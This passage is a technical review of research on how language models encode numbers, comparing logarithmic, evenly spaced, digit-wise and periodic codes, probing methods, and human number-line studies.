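Waves can also be present without being readable, as Fu and colleagues showed by replacing the numbers in training text at random. They found the same waves, with periods of 2, 5 and 10, in every system they examined, including an LSTM, an older type of network. The LSTM had a stronger period-10 wave than a transformer (the standard design for language models) trained on the same text, but a linear probe could read the last digit only from the transformer. A wave means that numbers ending in 3 differ on average from those ending in 4, but the two groups may still overlap too much for a probe to separate them.

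Probes could read a number's last digit almost perfectly from pretrained transformers with 124 million to 671 billion parameters. The periods in these models' number representations appear to come from the way people write numbers. When Fu and colleagues trained models on addition in base 15, the models instead encoded remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15. Models trained in base 16 developed no such code. The convergence among pretrained models is therefore good evidence of a shared solution to decimal notation, but it does not show that this is the only way models represent numbers.

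### Five numbers in a digit-wise code

A small example shows how far a digit-wise code can imitate compression. The numbers 8, 9, 10, 11 and 100 become 008, 009, 010, 011 and 100, and each digit sits on its own circle of radius 1. The straight-line distance between two digits k steps apart on a circle is 2 sin(πk/10), which is 0.62 for one step, 1.18 for two and 1.62 for three. The distance between two numbers is the square root of the sum of the squared digit distances. From 9 to 10, the tens and units digits each move one step, so the distance is √(0.62² + 0.62²) = 0.87.

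| Pair | Digit-wise distance | Logarithmic distance | Difference in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 9 | 0.62 | 0.12 | 1 |
| 9 and 10 | 0.87 | 0.11 | 1 |
| 10 and 11 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 8 and 11 | 1.73 | 0.32 | 3 |
| 10 and 100 | 0.87 | 2.30 | 90 |
| 8 and 100 | 1.33 | 2.53 | 92 |

Some of these distances look compressed. The step from 10 to 100 equals the step from 1 to 10, as it would on a logarithmic scale, and is no longer than the step from 9 to 10. The step from 9 to 10 is 1.4 times as long as the steps on either side, which is at the low end of the jumps Cacioli measured there.

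Other pairs do not show this resemblance. The code places 8 closer to 100 than to 11. It puts 1 and 100 only 0.87 apart, although on a logarithmic scale they should be twice as far apart as 1 and 10. It places 801 and 802 as far apart as 1 and 2, so it produces no size effect.

Pure waves have the same limitation. If each wave of period T traces a circle of radius r_T, the squared distance between two numbers is

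d² = Σ 4 · r_T² · sin²( π(n₁ − n₂) / T ).

The formula depends only on the difference n₁ − n₂. Such a code can make numbers that are further apart easier to distinguish, at least over part of the range, but it cannot space large numbers more closely than small ones. Neither exact code can therefore produce the logarithmic geometry Cacioli found without additional information about size.

A floating-point code could do so. Zhu and colleagues mention this possibility, in which a model would store a number as a multiplier and a power of a fixed base. Computers normally use base 2, but in base 10, as in scientific notation, 347 becomes 3.47 × 10². Suppose the model places n at

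p(n) = e + (m − 1)/9, where n = m · 10^e and m is at least 1 but less than 10.

The position identifies n exactly and is always within 0.27 of log₁₀ n, which runs from 0 to 3 for the numbers 1 to 1,000. The numbers are evenly spaced from 1 to 10 and again from 10 to 100, but they are ten times closer together in the second stretch. This version of the view best explains the curves. It also narrows the disagreement, because a model with this code really would place larger numbers closer together.

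### Whether short ranges explain the linear results

Cacioli offers a way to reconcile the logarithmic and linear findings: a smooth logarithmic curve is almost straight over a short range, so a linear probe can succeed on it. The mathematics is sound. For a small step d,

ln(n + d) = ln n + d/n − d²/(2n²) + …

From 100 to 110, a logarithmic curve is nearly straight, because the term that bends it is only 5% as large as the straight-line term. This does not explain the results of Zhu and colleagues, whose numbers ran from 10 to nearly 10 billion. Over that range, a logarithmic curve departs from a straight line by as much as 81% of its total height. Their probes succeeded because they were predicting the logarithm of each number, so their success does not conflict with compressed storage.

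The hidden states are not always smooth over short ranges, either. In *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, Cacioli compared the distances between hidden states for numbers from 70 to 130 with distances on a smooth logarithmic scale. The best rank correlation for any layer was 0.44 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 0.14 in Mistral-7B-Instruct, compared with 0.92 and 0.89 for the numbers 4 to 20. An evenly spaced scale would not fit much better, because it would rank the pairs from 70 to 130 in much the same order. Adding a step at 100, where numbers gain a third digit, raised the correlations to 0.68 and 0.32, so differences in digits can matter more than the logarithmic curve over short ranges.

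*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reports a result that does conflict with logarithmic spacing. After the first layer of GPT-J, the main direction of variation among the hidden states for 0 to 99 placed the numbers at roughly even intervals. A logarithmic curve would not look straight over this range, since between 1 and 99 it departs from a straight line by almost half its height. However, the model and layer differ from Cacioli's, and the main direction of variation need not be the one that best tracks magnitude. When the researchers extended the range to 360, the positions along the main direction jumped at 100.

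### Several codes in one hidden state

A hidden state with 4,096 entries has room for all of these codes. Three digit circles need six dimensions and a magnitude line needs one. If the codes use perpendicular directions, their squared distances simply add:

total² = (magnitude distance)² + (digit distance)² + (distance from everything else)².

A good fit for one number code is not evidence that a model lacks others. Suppose the magnitude line is logarithmic, as in the table, and the digit circles have a radius of 0.25. The digits then contribute almost all of the distance between 801 and 802, but only about 1% of the squared distance between 10 and 100. A curve fitted to numbers from 1 to 1,000 would mostly reflect the logarithm, even though the model could still distinguish 801 from 802 by their digits. A probe for either code would succeed, because it can ignore the directions the other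 code uses.

Kantamneni and Tegmark found such a mixture in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They described the hidden state for a number a as a helix, which combines a line with circles:

h(a) = C · [ a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), … ],

with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. C is a matrix that assigns each term a direction, and the directions for the waves were mostly perpendicular. To see which parts GPT-J uses, they gave it a problem with the wrong number and then inserted a fitted version of the right number's hidden state. The table shows how much this raised the score of the right answer in the most responsive layer:

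| What they inserted | a + b | a ÷ 5, rounded down |
|---|---|---|
| The original hidden state | 8.34 | 5.48 |
| Line and circles | 7.21 | 4.55 |
| Circles only | 6.83 | 4.25 |
| A smooth polynomial in a | 3.09 | 4.55 |

For addition, the circles accounted for most of the helix's performance. For division, where nearby numbers often have the same answer, a smooth function of the value did as well as the helix, so the model may use different parts of the same hidden state for different tasks.

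A model that does exact arithmetic may still have an approximate number line, because an approximate code can contribute to an exact answer. *Close enough?* (2026) summarises a 2024 finding by Tianyi Zhou and colleagues that some parts of a model estimate the size of a sum with slow waves while others work out remainders with fast ones. If the estimate places a sum between 829 and 838, and its remainder after division by 10 is 3, the sum must be 833.

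Engineers have deliberately combined exact and compressed representations of numbers. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) describes a number encoder that adds waves with power-of-ten periods to a separate term for the number's logarithm.

*Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) warns that many concepts share directions in a trained model's hidden state, so a shape that a probe finds for one concept may belong to another. There is strong evidence that models store precise information about numbers, but much weaker evidence that their number representations only look compressed. To test the second claim, researchers could remove the digit and wave directions from the hidden states and check whether the remaining distances are still logarithmic.

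### The search for periodic structure that never ran

Cacioli planned to look for waves in the variation that the fitted curves left unexplained, but only if R² fell below 0.20 in most of the later layers for some model and type of quantity. That never happened, so the test did not run. Cacioli reports no evidence of leftover periodic structure, but without the test, this does not count against wave codes. Low R² was also a poor condition for running the test, because a logarithmic curve can fit well even when waves are present.

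The choice of numbers also limits the test. Of Cacioli's 17 numbers above 9, 16 are multiples of 10, and the exception is 15. Waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 have the same value at every multiple of 10, so they add nothing to the distances between those 16 numbers. The sample therefore leaves out much of the exact code and may make the logarithmic pattern look cleaner than it would for numbers such as 47, 53 and 811. Cacioli claims only that the distances are logarithmic, and says this does not establish that a model stores each number as a single logarithm.

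## What a fitted number line can and cannot identify

All four views can produce a roughly logarithmic curve. A good fit therefore supports a compressed number line only if the rival explanations would have fitted worse, and many published analyses don't include that comparison. Psychologists faced this problem long before language models, because two quite different mental number lines predict almost the same choices.

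### Two number lines that predict the same choices

Dehaene proposes a number line with logarithmic spacing and the same amount of noise everywhere. In 2000, Randy Gallistel and Rochel Gelman defended an alternative with even spacing and scalar variability, meaning that the noise around a number grows in proportion to its size. Part of its appeal is that magnitudes are easier to add on an even scale than on a logarithmic one.

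The two can be compared through discriminability, d′, which is the distance between the average positions of two numbers divided by the noise in that distance. For a smaller number n₁, a larger number n₂ and a noise coefficient w,

- logarithmic line, constant noise: d′ = ln(n₂/n₁) / (√2 · w)
- even line, proportional noise: d′ = (n₂ − n₁) / (w · √(n₁² + n₂²))

Multiplying both numbers by ten leaves either value unchanged, so both lines obey Weber's law. With w at 0.15, they give these results:

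| Pair | d′, logarithmic | d′, even | Correct, logarithmic | Correct, even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 12 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 80.5% | 80.3% |
| 9 and 13 | 1.73 | 1.69 | 95.8% | 95.4% |
| 10 and 20 | 3.27 | 2.98 | 99.95% | 99.86% |

The two models' values of d′ differ more as the ratio grows, but at large ratios almost every answer is correct under both models. Their accuracies differ most at a ratio of about 9 to 13, by 0.4 percentage points. An experimenter would need roughly 17,000 trials with that one pair to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That estimate is optimistic because researchers fit w to the same data, and a slightly different w would remove much of the difference.

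Choices alone cannot reveal how the numbers are spaced without an assumption about the shape of the noise, and more trials would not change this. A comparison depends only on which of two positions lies further along the line. Suppose someone stretches the logarithmic line with an exponential function, so that the numbers become evenly spaced. The noise around each number then widens in proportion to the number's size, but the order of the two positions stays the same on every trial, and so does the choice. The small differences in the table arise only because the formula for the even line assumes symmetrical noise, whereas the stretched line has skewed noise.

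In 2003 Dehaene argued in *The neural basis of the Weber–Fechner law* that Andreas Nieder and Earl Miller had settled the matter in favour of the logarithmic line by recording number neurons in monkeys. But *Sources of noise during accumulation of evidence* reports experiments with rats whose results fitted both accounts. *Comparing apples and pears in studies on magnitude estimations* points out that studies supporting the logarithmic line have usually asked people to compare quantities, while others asked for absolute estimates, so the choice of task may have affected the results.

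In people, response times can distinguish a logarithmic number line from an even one with proportional noise. *The Approximate Number System Acuity Redefined* uses a diffusion model, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold. If the line is even, comparing 9 dots with 12 supplies the same average evidence as comparing 18 with 21, because both pairs differ by 3. The larger pair only adds variability from trial to trial, which in this model makes answers less accurate but faster. People were less accurate with the larger pair (76% against 85%), but they were also slower (538 milliseconds against 526). This favours the logarithmic line, provided that proportional noise affects the decision in the way the model assumes.

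In language models, researchers can measure the spread of the hidden states directly. The spread should grow as n to the power 1 if the line is even with proportional noise, and as n to the power 0 if it is logarithmic with constant noise. Cacioli found that the spread declined along the main number axis, but the decline was much weaker across the whole hidden state, where the fitted power was between −0.03 and −0.05. It was within 0.01 of zero after Cacioli removed the shifts that each sentence causes in the hidden states of all the numbers. The nearly constant spread and logarithmic spacing are together much closer to Dehaene's line than to Gallistel and Gelman's.

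However, the spread may not be noise in the relevant sense. It correlated at about 0.84 with the log frequency of each number in text, and Cacioli suggests that common numbers have more varied representations because they occur in more varied contexts. A later layer could also stretch the scale again before the model uses it, as an exponential function stretches a logarithmic line.

### A size effect without compression

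The distance effect cannot show compression, so much of the evidence for compression in the earliest studies of language models comes from the size effect. The size effect concerns pairs that are the same distance apart, but Shah and colleagues fitted their straight line to averages over all pairs with the same smaller number, m, whatever the distance between the two numbers.

With the numbers 1 to 9, the partners of m run from m + 1 to 9, so the average distance in each group is

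(1 + (9 − m)) / 2 = (10 − m) / 2.

Among pairs of different whole numbers from 1 to 9, the average distance between the two numbers falls from 4.5 when the smaller number is 1 to 1 when it is 8. Pairs with a larger smaller number would therefore be more similar on average even on an evenly spaced number line, so comparing pairs by their smaller number would show a size effect without any compression.

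Scoring two ideal number lines in the same way shows how misleading this is. The table gives their R² for each of the three effects, calculated as if similarity falls in proportion to distance along the line, next to the averages that Shah and colleagues found.

| Effect | Even line | Logarithmic line | Average of the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.950 |
| Size | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.654 |
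| Ratio | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.789 |

The size score is supposed to detect compression, but it is perfect for the evenly spaced line and lower for the logarithmic line, because the logarithmic averages do not fall on a straight line. The strong size effect for digits is therefore not evidence of compression, and the weak one for number words is not evidence against it. Only the ratio score is higher for the logarithmic line, and the models' average ratio score is closer to the value for the even line. That does not show that their spacing is even, since any irregularity in the hidden states lowers all three scores.

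Shah and colleagues acknowledge that averaging hides how much the similarities vary within each group, and they rely on the ratio effect to capture this variation. Neither their main analysis nor their appendix holds distance fixed. In the appendix, they do compare layers to test whether the distance and size effects help explain the ratio effect. In the smaller versions of the models, layers with a strong distance effect also had a strong ratio effect (p = 0.001), but the size effect had no significant relationship with the ratio effect (p = 0.26). In the larger versions, both the distance and size effects were related to the ratio effect.

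*The Representational Geometry of Number*, by Hu, Niu and Varma, uses the same kind of regression, predicting similarity from the smaller number of each pair. Even without averaging, an evenly spaced number line would produce a correlation of 0.5 over the 36 pairs, which would count as strong evidence of a size effect in an ordinary significance test (p = 0.002). The study found no size effect for Qwen2.5-Math in some tasks. Even spacing would not explain this absence, so something must have offset the built-in trend, for example wider spacing between large numbers than between small ones.

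Comparing the eight neighbouring pairs, from 1 vs 2 to 8 vs 9, solves this problem. On an evenly spaced line, all eight pairs are equally similar, whatever formula turns distance into similarity, while on a logarithmic line they become more similar as the numbers grow. Banks and colleagues corrected for a related overlap in their human data, and researchers could correct for this one using the similarities they have already computed for language models.

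### Measuring the line across powers of ten

A much wider range of numbers should make compression easier to detect. *Number Representations in LLMs* used the numbers 1 to 20 and groups of 40 around higher powers of ten, such as 81 to 120 and 981 to 1,020. The prompt showed three random numbers, each followed by an equals sign and a copy of itself, and then a new number with an equals sign. The researchers took the hidden state at the last equals sign and kept only the cases where the model copied the new number correctly.

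They reduced the hidden states to a single dimension in two ways. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the hidden states vary most, without using the numbers' values. Partial least squares (PLS) is supervised. It takes a target for each hidden state, here the number itself, and finds the direction that varies most closely with that target.

To measure the spacing, the researchers averaged the positions in each group and fitted the gaps between successive groups with

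gap = α · βⁱ,

where i counts the groups. They call β the scaling rate index. If β is 1, every tenfold increase covers the same distance, as on a logarithmic line. If β is 10, each gap is ten times as wide as the last, as on an even line. Values below 1 mean stronger compression than a logarithm. If positions follow a power function with exponent p, the index is 10^p, so the exponent of 0.01 that Cacioli fitted in other models would correspond to an index of about 1.02.

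The researchers also calculated the rank correlation between the numbers and their positions, which is 1 when the order is perfect. For each method, they reported the layer where the single dimension fitted best.

| Model | Order, PCA | Index, PCA | Order, PLS | Index, PLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 4.65 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.96 | 1.15 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 2.62 |
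| Mistral-7B | 0.96 | 1.05 | 0.88 | 14.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.41 | 1.14 | 0.93 | 2.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.93 | 1.33 | 0.91 | 1.93 |

With PCA, the indices run from 0.54 to 1.33, which is logarithmic or somewhat more compressed for most models. With PLS, they run from 1.15 to 14.87. Mistral-7B has an almost exactly logarithmic line by one method and a line that spreads large numbers out even more than equal spacing would by the other. Although the value of 14.87 is very unstable (its standard deviation over repeated runs is 8.28) and the two methods selected different layers, no single index describes how Mistral spaces its numbers.

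### Why PCA and PLS disagree

The researchers prefer PCA because PLS pulls the line towards its target and so distorts the original spacing, which is a reasonable criticism. When the target is the raw value, the largest group dominates the calculation, and PLS favours any direction that pushes that group far from the rest. If the target had been the logarithm of the value, PLS would have favoured a direction with more equal gaps.

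The same caution applies to probes with a logarithmic target, such as those Yuchi and colleagues trained. Hidden states have thousands of entries, so a probe can often find one direction that roughly follows the logarithm and another that roughly follows the value itself.

PCA avoids choosing a target, but its result depends on which numbers are in the sample and on everything else that differs between them. The main direction accounted for only 31% to 60% of the variation in the hidden states. A number's value can be easy to recover even if it isn't what varies most. Davies, Nzoyem Ngueguin and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Do Not Embed Numbers Continuously*, report a similar contrast in embeddings from major providers, where linear models reconstructed the numbers with an R² of at least 0.95 but principal components explained less than 40% of the variance.

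An index of spacing means little when the numbers are badly out of order along the fitted line. For Llama-3.1-8B, PCA gives an index of 1.14, close to logarithmic, but a rank correlation of only 0.41. PLS finds a well-ordered direction in the same model (0.93), but at a different layer. Later in the paper, the researchers dismiss indices as unreliable when the rank correlations are 0.62 and 0.63. By that standard, the PCA index for Llama-3.1-8B is also unreliable.

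### Digit count and the letter control

With these groups of numbers, the index also can't distinguish a logarithmic number line from a count of digits. Each group straddles a power of ten, and the average number of digits rises by almost exactly one from group to group: 1.55 for 1 to 20, 2.53 for 81 to 120, and 3.53 for 981 to 1,020. A model whose hidden states recorded only the number of digits would have nearly equal gaps between groups and therefore an index of about 1, the same as a model with a logarithmic number line.

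A model that registered only digit count would also appear to order numbers well. With three or four groups, digit count alone gives a rank correlation of 0.96 or 0.97, and no correlation in the table is higher. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish a line that orders 85, 115 and 990 by value from a code that registers only whether a number has two, three or four digits.

The researchers anticipated a version of this problem and repeated the analysis with random letter strings whose lengths matched the tokenized numbers. Under PCA, a single direction explained less of the variation for letters (16% to 24%) than for numbers. They take this as evidence that numbers, unlike random letters, form a line.

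But the control also shows how strongly length alone can affect the fit. In Pythia-2.8B and Mistral-7B, PCA ordered the letter strings with a rank correlation of 0.89, with indices of 0.53 and 0.60. In Llama-3.1-8B, PCA ordered the letters better than the numbers. Under PLS, whose target treated each string as a number in base 26, letters were well ordered in all six models (0.81 to 0.93), and the index was between 0.88 and 0.97 in five of them. By this measure, random letters are about as close to logarithmic as numbers are, even though they name no quantity.

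A second experiment avoided numerals in the prompt by asking about the birth years of celebrities and the populations of places. For birth years in Llama-3.1-8B, PLS gave a rank correlation of 0.84 and an index of 0.50, which the researchers interpret as strong compression. But they divided the answers into four equally sized groups instead of groups around powers of ten, so an index of 1 no longer means that the number line is logarithmic. If each group contained the same number of people, and most of the celebrities were born in recent decades, the later groups would be closer together in time, and the gaps between them would shrink even if the number line were evenly spaced.

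These doubts matter for later work. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* cites a 2026 version of the paper, with the same title, as one reason for measuring differences between quantities on a logarithmic scale. Awad and colleagues also measure compression with a scaling factor from PCA. Their finding that compression follows the frequency of numbers in training text depends on the assumption that this factor measures how a model spaces values. If it also reflects digit count or tokenization, differences between tokenizers could explain some of the differences between models.

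### Rival explanations of the human number line

Researchers have fitted curves to the positions people choose for numbers on a visible line. A participant sees a line with 0 at one end and, for example, 100 at the other, and marks where a number belongs. Young children space small numbers too far apart and may put 10 near the middle, where it would fall on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 100. Robert Siegler and John Opfer reported in 2003 that estimates shift from a logarithmic to a linear pattern as children get older. In 2008 Dehaene and colleagues found a logarithmic pattern among the Munduruku, including adults.

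Many researchers took these curves as a picture of the mental number line. *On the origins of logarithmic number to position mapping* (Dotan and Dehaene, 2016) lists eleven studies that found compression in various tasks, and describes the approximate representation of numbers as a logarithmic line with constant noise. These studies show that the curves often bend, but at least three other accounts could also explain why.

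Korbinian Moeller and colleagues proposed in 2009 that young children's number line has two straight segments instead of one curve. One segment covers single-digit numbers and the other, with a shallower slope, covers two-digit numbers. Together they resemble a logarithmic curve, but on this account the bend at 10 comes from children's incomplete grasp of tens and units. *Number Representations in LLMs* cites this study as support for logarithmic encoding in people, although Moeller and colleagues offered their account as an alternative to it. Cacioli found a similar pattern in language models, where the distance between neighbouring numbers jumps between 9 and 10.

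Hilary Barth and Annie Paladino argued in 2011 that children judge a proportion. To place 10 on a line from 0 to 100, a child has to weigh the distance from 0 against the distance to 100. If the child perceives each distance as a power function of its true size, the estimate for x on a line of length N is

N · x^β / ( x^β + (N − x)^β ).

When β is 0.5, 10 lands at 25, so small numbers take up too much room, as they would on a logarithmic line. But 90 lands at 75, and the curve steepens again towards 100, whereas a logarithmic curve keeps getting flatter. The two accounts are therefore easy to confuse for small numbers but clearly different near the upper end.

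Guido Cicchini, Giovanni Anobile and David Burr suggested in 2014 that the bend arises because each trial influences the next. They found that people's placements of dot patterns on the number line drift towards the number they saw on the previous trial. Relying on recent experience makes sense when perception is noisy, and perception is noisier for large numbers, so people pull their estimates of large numbers further towards the middle. Averaging over trials then produces a compressed curve, even if the underlying scale is linear. The average curve cannot reveal this influence because averaging discards the order of the trials.

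Removing the upper end of the number line gives a more direct test, because people then have no proportion to judge. *Unbounding the mental number line* describes a version that Dale Cohen and Daryn Blanc-Goldhammer designed, which shows only the starting point and the distance from 0 to 1. The estimates showed no sign of reference points, and the errors grew with the size of the number. The researchers took these results as evidence for an evenly spaced line with scalar variability, but a logarithmic line with constant noise would also produce growing errors once people converted their positions back into ordinary distances.

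Even the basic shape of the fitted line varies between studies. *More linear than log?* tested children aged three to five with sets of items instead of numerals, and a linear model generally described their estimates better than a logarithmic one in all three experiments. One experiment also gave strong evidence of scalar variability, but another did not. If the youngest children's estimates can be more linear with sets than older children's are with numerals, the curve for numerals may partly reflect how children learn the notation.

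### Fits that tell the explanations apart

Comparing a logarithm with a straight line is a weak test, because the logarithm will fit almost any compressed pattern better. Cacioli improved the test by adding a power function, but all three candidates are smooth. The follow-up, *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, shows that a smooth curve can fit well and still miss a step. For the numbers 4 to 20 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the logarithmic scale had a rank correlation of 0.92, and adding a step at 10 raised it to 0.94.

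The gain is small but informative because Cacioli set the size of the step in advance, so adding it gave the fitted model no extra parameter. As expected, a step at 15 made the fit worse in all six models, as did a step at about 22°C in a series of temperatures, where people's descriptions change from cold to hot but the number of digits does not. The correlation of 0.92 was real, but it did not reveal the step.

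Predicting new data is a further safeguard, since a flexible curve can fit noise in the data used to construct it. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* tested several rival models in this way. It asked language models to compare measurements such as 110 cm and 1.2 m, and recorded how strongly they preferred one answer. The researchers fitted each rival to 20,000 examples and tested it on 5,000 others. These are the results for metric lengths in Qwen3-4B-Base:

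| What the rival model uses | R², all test pairs | R², near-ties |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of the true ratio | 0.690 | 0.022 |
| Which number is larger and which unit is larger | 0.817 | 0.763 |
| A broad set of simple cues | 0.886 | 0.687 |

The logarithm of the true ratio explains more than two thirds of the variation over all the pairs, but almost none among near-ties, where one length is less than about 1.6 times the other. Among near-ties, two yes-or-no facts, whether a length has the larger number and whether it has the larger unit, explain three quarters of the variation. These cues favor different answers when 110 cm is compared with 1.2 m, so a model that relies on them will make systematic mistakes. When the lengths are very different, the cues usually agree with the true ratio, and the two accounts make similar predictions. A good logarithmic fit over all the pairs therefore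 doesn't establish that Qwen compares lengths on a logarithmic scale.

Most of the overall R² therefore comes from pairs that cannot distinguish the explanations. This result is for measurements with units, and plain numbers may behave differently, but the same imbalance is likely in any sample with many easy pairs. Researchers can correct it by choosing pairs for which the explanations predict different results. The table gives two examples, showing the ratio between two hidden-state distances under four simple accounts. The last column assumes the digit-wise code with one circle per digit.

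| Distances to compare | Logarithmic line | Even line | Digit count only | Digit circles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 to 190, relative to 810 to 890 | 5.8 | 1 | Both zero | 1 |
| 98 to 102, relative to 94 to 98 | 0.96 | 1 | Only 98 to 102 differ | 1.1 |

In the first row, the three-digit numbers in each pair differ by 80, and only the tens digit changes, from 1 to 9. If the first distance were still several times the second, neither digit count nor edit distance could explain it. In the second row, the numbers in each pair differ by 4, and the two pairs have almost the same spacing on a logarithmic line, so a large difference between their distances would suggest an effect of the change from two digits to three. A single pair could be misleading, since 110 may be unusual in other ways, but many pairs with the same pattern would give a reliable average.

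This design would still not show whether a number line was learned from the contexts in which numbers appear or shaped by how often they appear, because either process can place 110 and 190 further apart than 810 and 890.

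## Whether comparison judgments use the compressed representation

If models compare numbers by their positions on a compressed line, their error rate should depend on the ratio between the two numbers, and their answers should change when researchers shift a number's internal representation along the line. Testing the first prediction requires comparisons that models sometimes get wrong, which rules out most pairs of plain numerals.

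### Cacioli's comparison tasks

Cacioli tested the Llama and Mistral models whose hidden states had shown logarithmic spacing. The main task asked which of two differently worded quantities was larger, such as "three dozen" or "twenty-eight". The larger was between 1.05 and 3 times the smaller, with 250 pairs at each of six ratios. These are the accuracies for all the tasks:

| Task | Example | Llama | Mistral |
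|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed wording (main task) | "three dozen" or "twenty-eight" | 78.5% | 74.8% |
| Percentages | 47% of 89 or 38% of 112 | 57.9% | 69.0% |
| Quantities in a short context | – | 90.6% | 86.3% |
| Plain digits | 47 or 83 | 99.9% | 50.0% |
| Durations | 1 year or 200 days | 47.9% | 47.1% |
| Distances | – | 49.7% | 50.0% |

In the main task, the ratio between the quantities predicted Llama's accuracy better than the absolute difference did (p = 0.006). The absolute difference was the better predictor for Mistral, although Mistral showed a ratio effect for quantities in context. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, which Cacioli added later, got 83.9% right in the main task, and the ratio again predicted accuracy better (p = 0.001). Llama before instruction tuning scored 50% because it could not follow the instruction, even though its representations of numbers were already logarithmically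 spaced.

Mistral scored 50% on plain digits because it chose by position regardless of the numbers. Cacioli concludes that Mistral has the number line but lacks a working link from it to the answer. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with Mistral's scores of 75% and 86% on tasks with more difficult wording. In Cacioli's first patching experiment, which also used plain numerals, both models scored above 97%. The question format more likely caused the 50% score. Llama and Mistral had also chosen by position in the main task until Cacioli labelled the options A and B and used each model's chat format.

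Cacioli summarised each model's performance in the main task with a Weber fraction: 0.20 for Llama, 0.53 for Mistral and 0.18 for Qwen. The Llama and Qwen estimates fall within the human range of about 0.10 to 0.25, but both are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for Llama runs from 0.04 to 0.36. An observer with a Weber fraction of 0.04 would get 81% of the hardest pairs right, while one at 0.36 would get only 54%. The interval for Qwen runs from 0.04 to 1.53, and an observer at 1.53 would get only 69% right even when one quantity is three times the other.

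### How well Llama fits Weber's law

A single Weber fraction is a good summary only if it describes performance at every ratio. With w at 0.20, Dehaene's formula for the chance of a correct answer gives

- ratio 1.05: Φ(0.049 / 0.283) = 57%
- ratio 3: Φ(1.099 / 0.283) = more than 99.9%.

Llama scored 75.2% on the hardest pairs (ratio 1.05), much better than this observer, and 89.2% on the easiest (ratio 3), much worse than the observer. The observer's predicted scores barely change if 0.20 instead means the relative difference at which an observer is right 75% of the time. Llama's score on the hardest pairs corresponds to a Weber fraction of 0.05, and its score on the easiest to 0.63, about twelve times as large.

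The scores between these extremes fit Weber's law no better. Cacioli reports that accuracy rose steadily with the ratio. Since each ratio had the same number of pairs and overall accuracy was 78.5%, the four middle ratios must have averaged about 77%, and none could have exceeded about 81%. Llama's accuracy was therefore nearly flat over five of the six ratios and rose clearly only at the last. An observer who followed Weber's law but sometimes guessed would also fall short of 100% at a ratio of 3, but would improve most at the small ratios and then level off.

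At a ratio of 3, Llama still got about one pair in nine wrong, and the closeness of the numbers is unlikely to explain those mistakes. Llama may have misread some of the expressions, which would also explain why so many errors were unrelated to the ratio. Llama's accuracy did depend on the ratio, but calling its behaviour Weber-like overstates how closely it followed Weber's law.

Weber's law also requires the Weber fraction to be the same for small and large numbers. Cacioli planned to test this but did not, because under the plan an overall Weber fraction in the human range was also enough to meet the criterion. In a separate analysis, Llama's sensitivity varied by about 29% around its mean across number sizes, which Cacioli describes as partial constancy.

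The model that Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich trained on artificial sequences comes closer to Weber's law. Its accuracy implies a Weber fraction of 0.10 at a ratio of 14 to 15 and 0.26 at a ratio of 1 to 2. The two fractions still differ, but by a factor of 2.5 rather than twelve.

In Dehaene's model, mistakes occur because a number's position on the line varies from one occasion to the next. Cacioli's models always gave their most probable answer, so the same prompt produced the same answer every time. Any ratio effect must therefore come from differences between pairs, not from random variation within a pair. Qwen was far more certain of its answers than Llama, yet its ratio effect was stronger. The nearest thing to noise in these models is the spread of a number's hidden states across sentences. Cacioli found in the follow-up study that this spread shrinks slightly as numbers grow.

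A model's confidence can also vary with the numbers when its choice does not. In *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, Llama-3-8B without instruction tuning chose answers purely by position, but the gap between its scores for the two answers still depended on whether the numbers fell on opposite sides of a digit boundary. This effect was larger than in any of the other five models. A distance effect in a model's confidence is therefore weak evidence that the model compared the numbers.

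### Chance performance on durations and distances

Both models represented durations and distances with logarithmic geometry but performed at chance when comparing them. Cacioli calls this the study's most informative result because it shows that a model can have a compressed representation without being able to use it.

The task also required unit conversion. To compare 1 year with 200 days, a model has to know how years relate to days as well as which quantity is larger. Because the hidden states reflected the unit more than the amount, Cacioli's study plan called for expressing all durations in seconds and all distances in metres. Cacioli did not make this change, reasoning that both models were at chance anyway and that better scores would not have changed the overall verdict. Without the change, the scores could reflect a failure to convert units, to compare magnitudes, or both.

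### Shifting numbers along the line

Awad and colleagues found that weaker compression correlates with more accurate comparison, but a correlation between geometry and accuracy cannot show that a model uses its number line. Activation patching gives more direct evidence.

Cacioli trained a probe to predict the logarithm of a number from its hidden state and took the probe's weights as the direction of magnitude. In 200 comparison prompts, Cacioli then shifted hidden states along this direction by four different amounts and measured the change in the probability of the answer. Shifts along ten random directions served as a control. The first attempt used plain numerals, which the models compared too well for a shift to make much difference. Cacioli then repeated it with the mixed wording of the main task:

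| Model and layer | Average change in probability | Relative to random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 5 | 0.028 | 4.07 times |
| Llama, layer 23 | 0.001 | 1.22 times |
| Mistral, layer 13 | 0.011 | 2.85 times |
| Mistral, layer 22 | 0.001 | 2.29 times |

The logarithmic geometry was clearest in the later layer of each model. Cacioli concludes that early layers use magnitude to compare numbers, while the better-organised line in later layers serves some other purpose, such as predicting the text that follows. The pattern is much clearer in Llama than in Mistral, where the two layers had similar effects relative to random directions.

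Even the largest effect is small, at 0.028 (less than three percentage points) on a task that Llama got right 79% of the time. But the effect grew steadily with the size of the shift and went in the expected direction, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

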